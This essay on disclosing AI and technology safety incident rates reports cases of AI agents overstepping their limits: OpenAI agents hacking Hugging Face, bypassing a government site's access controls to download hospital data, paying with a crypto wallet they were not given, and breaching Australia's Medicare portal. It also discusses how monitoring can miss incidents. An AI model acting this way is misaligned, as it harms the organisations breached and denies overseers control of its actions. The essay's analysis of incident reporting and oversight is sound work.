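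ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted OpenAI's percentages into 560,000 and 1.2 million people. heise online's *ChatGPT* wrote that millions discuss suicidal plans with the chatbot every week, which overstates the estimate of 1.2 million. Both 0.15% and 1.2 million accurately describe the estimate. If OpenAI had published them together, it could have explained the larger number.

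Both numbers count people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so neither is an incident rate. OpenAI also gave no comparison with the general population. To measure harm done by ChatGPT, it would have to count the bad replies ChatGPT gave those people. OpenAI estimated that replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common, but it did not give the rate before or after.

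Without the underlying rate, readers can't tell how many bad replies remain after a 65% cut. The rate could have fallen from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week, 42,000 bad replies a week would remain in the first case and 4,200 in the second. The company's test scores can't supply that rate, because it chose difficult conversations for the tests and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

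OpenAI also acknowledged that detecting a rare condition produces false alarms, and that catching more of the real cases means accepting more false alarms. Suppose 0.10% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of all users, 0.08% correctly and 0.07% wrongly, so almost half of the flagged users would be false alarms. Another detector could produce the same 0.15% while missing most of the real cases.

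The choice of denominator also affects the reported rate. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages. It published both figures, which is good practice because a company could make a problem look smaller by reporting only the share of messages.

### OpenAI's reports of misbehaving agents

OpenAI began to publish reports of individual incidents more systematically after July 2026, when its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes the first six reports, from September. OpenAI's new reporting policy covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems.

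*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, which OpenAI classed as critical, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct. In another case, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

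The people affected also sometimes learned of incidents late. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A three-month delay can look like a cover-up, whatever the reason for it.

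The reports let readers judge how serious each incident was and how long OpenAI took to find it. But readers can't calculate an incident rate, because OpenAI did not say how many tasks its agents had done or how many transcripts it had searched. They also can't tell whether the agents behaved worse in May and June, whether OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly, or whether it has yet to find incidents from later months.

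*Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on preventing AI misbehaviour, calls the incidents that developers have published a known undercount. Anthropic did report a denominator for its search, about 481 million transcripts, but its monitoring did not cover all use inside the company. *Deviant Machines* prefers a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute because a public body wrote it and it has a denominator.

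### What Waymo lets outsiders recalculate

Waymo publishes four data files: the miles its cars drove in each city, the miles driven in each part of a city, the federal report number and severity of each crash, and its comparisons with human drivers. It also gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate. The same kind of calculation for its roughly three serious-injury crashes gives an interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, far below the 58 that its benchmark implies.

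Waymo also explains a mistake that AI developers could easily repeat, which is comparing rates that count different things. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi firm counts its own crashed vehicles, so using the lower figure as its benchmark would make it look worse than it is.

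| Disclosure | Amount of use | Comparison | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in crisis, October 2025 | Not given | None with people who don't use ChatGPT | Turn the shares into head counts, using a user total from elsewhere |
| OpenAI's 19 agent incidents, 2026 | Not given | None | Judge how serious each case was and how late OpenAI found it |
| Waymo's crashes | Miles by city | Human drivers in the same areas | Recalculate the rates and question the benchmark |

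Waymo has advantages that AI developers lack. A federal order requires it to report crashes, and a mile is the same length for every company. But an AI "task" can be a one-line question or a week of programming. If customers start giving agents longer jobs, incidents per task could rise even if the agents cause no more incidents per hour. A developer would have to report its mix of tasks or use a steadier denominator, such as hours of work.

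### A worked incident statement

Suppose an AI developer's agents do 200 million tasks in three months, and the company finds 40 incidents, which it defines as unauthorised actions that harmed someone or could have.

incident rate = 40 ÷ 200 million = 0.2 per million tasks

The count would vary by chance even if the agents stayed the same. When rare events happen independently, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, here a little over 6, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side. The exact method that Waymo uses gives an interval of 28.6 to 54.5 incidents, or about 0.14 to 0.27 per million tasks.

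Missed incidents can distort a reported rate more than chance does. If monitoring catches half of all incidents, a reported rate of 0.2 per million means a real rate of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 per million. That is well outside the interval around the reported rate, which accounts only for chance variation in the number of incidents found.

A company can estimate how many incidents it misses by running two separate monitoring systems. Suppose one finds 24 incidents and the other finds 23, with 7 in common, so together they find 40 different incidents. The second system found 7 of the first one's 24, or about 29%. If it also found about 29% of all incidents, there were about 79 in total, and the two systems together caught about half. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimated total is too low if both systems tend to find the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones, so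 the company should also plant fake incidents and see how many its monitoring catches.

If use doubles to 400 million tasks and the agents do not change, the company should expect about 80 incidents, the same rate as before. The larger count would narrow the interval to about 0.16 to 0.25 incidents per million tasks.

An overall incident rate can hide a dangerous product. Suppose a developer's AI products completed 200 million tasks with 40 incidents, a rate of 0.2 per million. If coding agents did 20 million of those tasks and caused 30 of the incidents, their rate would be 1.5 per million, against about 0.06 for everything else. A customer deciding whether to use a coding agent needs the rate for coding agents, because the overall rate would mislead her.

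Finally, suppose none of the 40 incidents was severe. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of severe incidents is 3 in 200 million tasks, or 1.5 per 100 million. At that rate, a billion tasks would produce 15 severe incidents, and a popular product could reach a billion tasks in about a year. If monitoring would miss half of severe incidents, the bound doubles. That assumption may be too pessimistic for deaths, but it is reasonable for data thefts, which can go unnoticed.

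In plain words, the company could publish this:

> From July to September, our agents did about 200 million tasks. We found 40 cases in which an agent did something nobody had authorised and harmed someone, or could have. That is 20 cases in every 100 million tasks, though chance alone could make this figure as low as 14 or as high as 27. Our tests suggest that we catch about half of all cases, so the real figure is probably nearer 40 in every 100 million. Coding agents did a tenth of the tasks and caused 30 of the 40 cases. In the previous three months we found 20 cases in 100 million tasks, so the number of cases doubled because use doubled, and the rate stayed the same. We found no case that killed or seriously injured anyone or caused a major loss. However, there could be as many as 15 such cases in every billion tasks, or more if we have missed some, and we might still have seen none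 so far. The true figure could also be far lower. These figures leave out use by our own staff and the model we released in October. An outside auditor has checked them against our records. You can download the list of cases, and we will correct it if we find more.

### Informing people and calming them

Experiments support some features of this statement. It gives numerical ranges where it can, because vague admissions of uncertainty lowered trust more than ranges did. It names the group and the period, as the guide for medical writers recommends. It raises the obvious objections before a critic does, which helped the company in Johnson's asbestos trial. All of this evidence comes from subjects other than AI.

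The rest of the statement is based on judgement. No experiment has tested whether readers understand an estimate of missed incidents, whether they take "as many as 15" as a prediction, or whether an auditor's name makes them believe an AI company. The statement includes these details because a careful reader would be misled without them. Waymo has shown that a company can publish this much detail, but its data don't show whether doing so persuades anyone.

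Informing people and calming them can require different words. In the COVID-19 experiments, participants preferred to see how many people were likely to survive and seemed to find the result less worrying, but they may have understood the numbers less well. The guidelines recommend giving the number of deaths and then translating it once into survivors. The invented company could truthfully advertise that 99.99998% of its tasks were free of known incidents, but this would probably inform people less than the statement does, even if it calmed more of them.

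Wiedemann and Schütz asked people how threatened they felt, and van der Bles and colleagues asked mainly how far people trusted the number and its source. By those measures, a message that makes people rightly more worried or doubtful counts as a failure. A developer testing its own statement could ask readers how many incidents they expect in the next 100 million tasks, whether the company finds them all, and whether a severe one could happen. It should publish the version that produces the most correct answers, even if another version leaves readers happier.

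### Reporting duties and audits in late 2026

The law requires little reporting of incident rates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the act applies to only a few companies, covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and does not require public disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, has the same limits.

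California's definition of deception by a model is particularly narrow. It excludes anything that happens in a test designed to provoke deception, and it covers only deception that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. *Deviant Machines* finds that nearly all the incidents it discusses appear to fall outside the law, though it leaves individual cases to legal analysis.

European reporting rules also have gaps. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But when its agents filled a German wiki, the incident did not fit either category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Even if the rules covered every incident, they would not produce an incident rate unless companies also had to report how much people use their products.

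Audits are mostly voluntary. In September 2026 AI executives agreed with President Trump to accept outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. An auditor could check an incident count like the invented one only if the company let it compare the published cases with the logs.

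Most Americans want more than voluntary promises from AI companies. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,202 adults, taken just before the White House agreement. In that survey, 91% wanted guardrails of some kind, and a smaller but still large majority wanted the law to make AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks, even if that slowed development. The survey also found that 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

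Both polls followed the attack on Hugging Face, which probably increased support for outside checks. But Verasight's survey found similarly large majorities in favour of published test results and independent reviewers. None of these polls asked whether people would believe a favourable result, even from an independent tester.

### What to put first, and who should report it

A company that leads with its incident rate gives readers the most useful figure for harms that are common enough to count, and keeps them from mistaking growth in use for growing danger. But readers may take a low rate of small incidents as evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because their capabilities were limited, and a count of unauthorised purchases would not show when those capabilities had grown.

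Leading with the worst case and the unknowns suits a developer whose greatest danger has never happened. OpenAI did something similar when it published its first six reports, adding that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Innsbruck experiments suggest that such messages make people feel more threatened, which is not an objection if the threat is real. A stronger objection is that readers cannot judge a worst case without some indication of its likelihood. Even a rough bound, such as 15 in a billion tasks, is more useful than "we cannot rule it out".

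An independent body could stop companies from choosing flattering definitions and would let readers compare companies. *Deviant Machines* argues that a good system would also count the cases that safeguards contained, which companies have less reason to publish. But the body would depend on companies for the logs. It would also have to decide what the reports are for and which incidents companies must report, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists both as unsolved questions.

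Outsiders without company data have to estimate how much AI is used before they can calculate an incident rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a public database of 1,200 incidents, estimates usage from proxy measures, and corrects for late reports and bursts of media attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI use is growing much faster than recorded incidents, which suggests that the incident rate is falling. But its incident index combines actual harm with thwarted misuse and lawsuits, so the index can't show how often AI harms anyone.

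The three policies work best together. An independent body should set the definitions, require companies to report both incidents and use, and check the figures. Each company can then write its own statement. For harms that are common enough to count, the statement should lead with the rate. For catastrophic risks, it should begin with the worst case and what nobody yet knows, because the rate provides almost no evidence about those risks. Driverless car companies already do part of this, since they must report crashes. AI developers would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and what counts as a task.

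## Whether misplaced confidence is as serious as misplaced fear

A badly worded safety record can leave people too frightened to use a safe product or too relaxed about a dangerous one. Risk researchers have written more about excessive fear, partly because their field began with engineers who thought the public was too afraid. But both mistakes kill people, and researchers have tried to count the deaths.

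### Deaths from avoided flights

Many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some of them died on the road. Nobody recorded who had switched, so Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, looked for three changes in national statistics that should have begun after the attacks and faded within a year or so: less flying, more driving and more fatal crashes.

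Airline passengers travelled 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier. Before the September 11 attacks, Americans were driving about 0.9% more than in the previous year. For the next twelve months they drove about 3% more, and then the increase shrank to 0.5%. The rise after the attacks was largest on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips.

To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes for each month in 1996–2000 and added nine, because 2001 had started slightly worse. The twelve months from October 2001 had 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers he counts on the four hijacked planes.

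These are national totals, so they don't show whether the drivers who died had chosen to drive instead of fly. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a response to Gigerenzer's earlier work, raised the possibility of an ecological fallacy, inferring what individuals did from figures about a whole population. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) controlled for weather, road conditions and existing trends and still found 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001. They thought the attacks might account for as many as 2,300 driving deaths in total.

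The extra miles probably explain only part of the increase. About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2001. Driving grew about two percentage points faster than before, which at the average death rate would add some 840 deaths, roughly half of Gigerenzer's figure. Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that stress had made people drive worse, especially in the Northeast. Any deaths from stressed driving resulted from the attacks, not from avoiding planes. Some travellers may also have avoided airports because of the new security checks, not out of fear. Even so, 840 deaths is more than three times the number of passengers killed in the attacks.

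The fear was understandable, since nobody in October 2001 could rule out more hijackings. But Gigerenzer cites an estimate that a nonstop flight is about as risky as driving 12 miles. Boston to Los Angeles is about 3,000 miles by road, so flying would have had to become about 250 times as dangerous for driving to be safer. With the number of flights at the time, that would have meant losing an airliner and everyone aboard about every two days.

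Avoiding a feared technology does not always lead to more deaths. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months. But *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found no rise in road deaths like the one in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Road traffic in Spain also fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain's weaker car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism may explain the difference. The harm a fear does depends on what people do instead, and many Americans had nothing safer than the car to switch to.

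### Germany's closed reactors

A government can make the same mistake for a whole country. Within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimated what replaced them, using hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open.

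Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version of the study, the researchers estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost a total of about $12 billion a year. The published version gives an annual cost of €3 billion to €8 billion, still mostly from deaths. The researchers concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

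Death certificates don't attribute deaths to coal plants, so this death toll rests on estimates of how much pollution the plants emitted, where it went, and how much it raised death rates. The money figure also depends on the value economists put on a life. Supporters of the phase-out argue that closing reactors was part of the political bargain that built Germany's wind and solar power. If so, Germany would have had less renewable power without the closures, and they did less harm than the study implies. Opponents answer that the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power.

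Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or about €175 billion. If a German accident would cost the same, the closures would have to remove a yearly accident risk of roughly 2% to 5% to save the €3 billion to €8 billion a year needed to justify them. Ten German reactors had closed by the end of 2017. By 2011 the world had seen two very large releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years, which suggests a risk of about 0.14% a year for ten reactors. Two accidents are too few for a precise rate, but even the upper end of a 95% interval is about 0.5%.

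On these figures, the closures cost more than they saved unless a German accident would be several times as expensive as Fukushima, which is possible in such a densely populated country. But fear of accidents was only one reason for the decision. Germany had first passed a phase-out law in 2002, and many Germans also objected to nuclear waste and to the industry itself.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and he reported in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers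 gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lowest. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

The available evidence was closer to the engineers' view. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate for mature rockets below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Managers replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

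Estimates of the main engines' failure rate varied similarly. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 failures in 100 flights reasonable, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. Engineers therefore differed among themselves as well as with managers, possibly because those with more to lose from a high estimate were more confident.

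All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster returned safely, which would have happened about 79% of the time even if the true risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The managers also stayed confident despite clear warnings. Gas had eroded O-rings on several earlier flights. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its beams should not crack at all. The O-rings were likewise not supposed to erode, and nobody understood why some eroded more than others.

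NASA's standards for the engines had slipped too. Its original rule seems to have been that an engine could fly for a given time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. NASA replaced major parts so often that it began to apply the rule to parts, such as the turbopumps, instead of whole engines. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA let blades run for up to 1,375 seconds, the point at which it had first found a crack. It then counted a blade as a failure only if it had broken completely. No engine had ever failed by that definition, so anyone who saw only the count would have thought the record perfect.

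### Japan's safety myth

In Japan, misplaced confidence grew out of an effort to overcome public fear. Benedict (2014), in *The myth of absolute safety*, describes how memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and of the 1954 American bomb test that poisoned Japanese fishermen, made it hard to win public support for nuclear power. More than 30 million people signed a petition against nuclear weapons. Business leaders and officials who favoured nuclear power ran media campaigns to persuade people that the plants were safe, and eventually came to believe it themselves.

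The promise of absolute safety then made companies fear that any upgrade or accident drill would show the public that their nuclear plants were not perfectly safe, so they put off improvements and sometimes hid problems. In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company, or Tepco, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, simulated a tsunami up to 52 feet high. Higher sea walls would have taken about four years to build and cost several billion yen, which Tepco could afford. But a manager worried that spoiling the view for the sake of safety would lead local people to question the plant's operations, and the company did not build the walls. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave the area.

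Official inquiries agreed that overconfidence contributed to the Fukushima accident. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) partly blamed a widespread assumption that such an accident was "simply unthinkable". In the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, the commission's chairman wrote that people could and should have foreseen the disaster. A government-appointed panel found that the industry and the government were "bound by a myth of nuclear safety", Rappler reported.

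Investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the warnings that mattered, and Tepco's staff presumably saw other alarming studies that came to nothing. But the simulation was specific, and a tsunami had flooded the same coast in 869.

Once the accident began, officials did further damage by withholding forecasts of where the radioactive material would drift, because they feared a chaotic evacuation. When people learned of this two months later, it looked like a cover-up. The accident also frightened Germany into closing its reactors, so overconfidence in Japan helped cause what Jarvis and colleagues consider an overreaction.

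Some of the deaths that followed the Fukushima nuclear accident could be blamed on either misplaced confidence or misplaced fear. Fukushima prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath, while Japan's government has accepted one cancer death as caused by radiation. Overconfidence had left hospitals and towns without workable evacuation plans. Yet some frail patients would probably have lived longer if officials had been less afraid of radiation and had moved them later or not at all.

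### Near misses that make people bolder

NASA's managers treated the flights with eroded seals as successes, and experiments suggest that most people would do the same. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both very differently from the one who failed.

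In further experiments, people who learned of near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. A nervous flyer who knows the accident statistics makes the opposite mistake, feeling unsafe despite knowing that the risk is low.

A lucky escape can justify some reassurance if nobody knows the risk beforehand. But near misses mostly reveal little about the next event. Suppose each storm has a one-in-four chance of flooding a house. About 42% of owners who stayed at home through three storms would have avoided a flood by luck (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), and they would be the most inclined to ignore the next warning.

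Experience of real hazards doesn't seem to protect people from misplaced confidence. Newswise reported in 2011 that both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss with a flood or hurricane. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more care when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. This suggests that how a company describes an incident could affect how careful its customers are. Most of these experiments used imaginary decisions, though, so the size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain.

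### Trusting the car and the chatbot

Drivers who use driver-assistance systems have near misses without noticing them. A driver who looks at her phone for ten minutes while the car steers will usually come to no harm, and she may conclude that the car can drive itself. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three such systems, all of which require the driver to supervise. Yet 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

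The gap between the brands suggests that design and marketing matter, though the buyers also differ. In 2024 the American road-safety regulator closed an investigation of Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. It found "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which driver misuse apparently played a part. The regulator had no reliable count of miles driven with the system on, so these crashes do not show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

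Chatbot users make a similar mistake. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult a chatbot secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong than that of people who had no chatbot. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Using it also made people more confident, even when they answered wrong.

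By these figures, relying on the chatbot would raise a person's score as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Blindly trusting a good chatbot can therefore be better than refusing to use it, but still much worse than using it and checking the important answers.

Wrong answers matter a great deal in health advice. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some from doctors and others from an AI. Doctors had graded the AI's answers for accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from the AI. They rated even its inaccurate answers as trustworthy and said they would be likely to follow them. The researchers measured intentions, so it is unknown how many people would have acted on the advice.

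Misplaced confidence can let more errors through even as a tool improves. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its user checks half of its answers, so about 5 errors slip through. If the next version gets only 6 wrong but she stops checking, all 6 slip through.

A person can fear AI in general and still place too much trust in the AI tool she uses. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 54% were wary of trusting AI. Yet among employees who used it at work, 66% had relied on its output without checking it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it. The two groups are not identical, so the survey does not show how many people were wary of AI and also relied on it unchecked. But the AAA Foundation, which surveys the same population of drivers about both technologies, found that trust in supervised systems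 rose while comfort with robotaxis fell.

People can fear AI in general and still trust the chatbot they use. Questions about AI in general bring to mind jobs, elections and who is in charge, while a user with a chatbot open thinks of its recent answers, nearly all of which seemed fine. She knows the chatbot from her own use, in which rare failures seldom appear, but what she knows about AI comes from the news, which mostly reports failures. A campaign telling her that AI is safe might reduce a fear that has little effect on what she does, and make her less likely to check the chatbot's next answer.

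### Comparing the two mistakes

Refusing a safe technology can be as bad as using a dangerous one. Suppose that in every 100,000 uses, one system prevents 20 injuries and causes 5, while another prevents 5 and causes 20. Over 100,000 occasions, refusing the first system or using the second would each result in 15 additional injuries.

| System | Injuries prevented | Injuries caused | Mistake | Cost per 100,000 mistaken choices |
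|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 20 | 5 | Refusing it | 15 injuries |
| Harmful | 5 | 20 | Using it | 15 injuries |

Each mistake leads to 15 avoidable injuries per 100,000 times people make it, so someone who cares only about the number of injuries has no reason to prefer one to the other. The total then depends on how often people make each mistake. If people refuse the helpful system in 600,000 of a million possible uses, they suffer 90 avoidable injuries. If they accept the harmful one in 300,000 of a million, they suffer 45.

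By Waymo's figures, people have about three more injury crashes for every million miles they drive themselves instead of riding in its driverless taxis. On that measure, the widespread refusal to ride in them probably does more harm at present than excessive trust in them.

The two mistakes are not equally serious if one does more harm to people who had no say. The managers who were overconfident about Challenger were not aboard. A driver who trusts her car's assistance system too much may hit a cyclist, whereas a passenger who needlessly refuses a robotaxi and takes a bus harms hardly anyone. But fear can harm others too. Parents who refuse a vaccine put other people's children at risk, and smoke from the coal plants Germany ran in place of nuclear ones drifted over its neighbours.

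Irreversible harm can change the result much more. Suppose each use of the helpful system also carries a tiny chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Even if a death counts as only one injury, a chance of 1.5 in 100 million would add 15 to the expected harm per 100,000 uses and cancel the whole benefit. By the rule of three, a company would need 200 million uses without such an accident to show that the chance is below that level. Until then, nobody can tell from the record of ordinary injuries whether people who refuse the system are making a mistake. If the accident could destroy a country or end human life, nobody would be left to apply its lessons.

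People are also more likely to discover misplaced confidence than misplaced fear, because a person who avoids something harmless never finds out that it was harmless. Fazio, Eiser and Shook showed this in a 2004 experiment in which people played a computer game and learned by trial which kinds of bean were good to eat. Players learned to recognise the bad beans better than the good ones. They avoided any bean they thought was bad, so they never discovered their mistakes about it, whereas players who wrongly trusted a bean ate it and found out.

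When harm is common, overconfidence should correct itself faster than fear. Suppose each mistake affects 10 million uses a year and causes 1,500 injuries a year. If injuries expose the harmful system after one year, but people refuse the helpful one for ten, fear causes ten times as many injuries. When harm is rare and severe, overconfidence lasts longer than fear. Americans who avoided flying were mostly back on planes within about a year, but confidence in the shuttle lasted until it killed seven people, and Japan's safety myth lasted for decades.

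### Which mistake to guard against first

One position is that misplaced confidence and misplaced fear should be corrected alike. Sunstein's work on misfearing supports this, since he blames the same limits on human reasoning for needless fear and for indifference to serious risks. A government that agreed would give people the best available figures and accept what they then chose to fear or trust, unless their choices harmed others. This makes sense when the worst case is small enough that the figures already include it, as with seat belts and ordinary car crashes. It works badly when most of the expected harm comes from an event that has never happened, because two honest experts may then give probabilities that differ a thousandfold, as NASA's engineers and managers did.

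In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued for guarding first against overconfidence. He held that when technology could threaten the future of humanity, a prediction of disaster should count for more than a prediction of benefit. His argument depends on the worst case being vast and permanent, and on people being able to wait without serious harm. It is strongest for AI models that may soon be able to do much more than their predecessors. METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so it could become outdated without any accident revealing the change.

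Refusing a technology has a worst case too. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a general rule of precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. Germany's coal plants illustrate the problem. But he accepted a narrower version of the rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky came close to the opposite view, that needless fear deserves more attention. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies become safer by trying things, making mistakes and learning from them, and that people who demand proof of safety beforehand lose out on technologies that would have saved lives. Kalra and Groves's estimate of the lives that early use of driverless cars could save rests on similar reasoning. This position assumes that society can survive the worst case and learn from it. That holds for a faulty robotaxi or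 a chatbot that gives a wrong answer to a puzzle. It holds less well for a reactor beside a large city, and may not hold at all for an AI system that escapes human control.

The same product can call for confidence about one risk and caution about another. A city could let robotaxis carry passengers as soon as their crash record beats that of human drivers, since every month of delay leads to more injuries. It could also require the company to send each software update to a small part of the fleet first, so that a fault could not disable or crash thousands of cars on one day. This might delay an improvement by a few weeks, which is a small loss even if the feared fault never appears. Tepco's sea wall would have been a similar but more expensive precaution, and the company could have afforded it.
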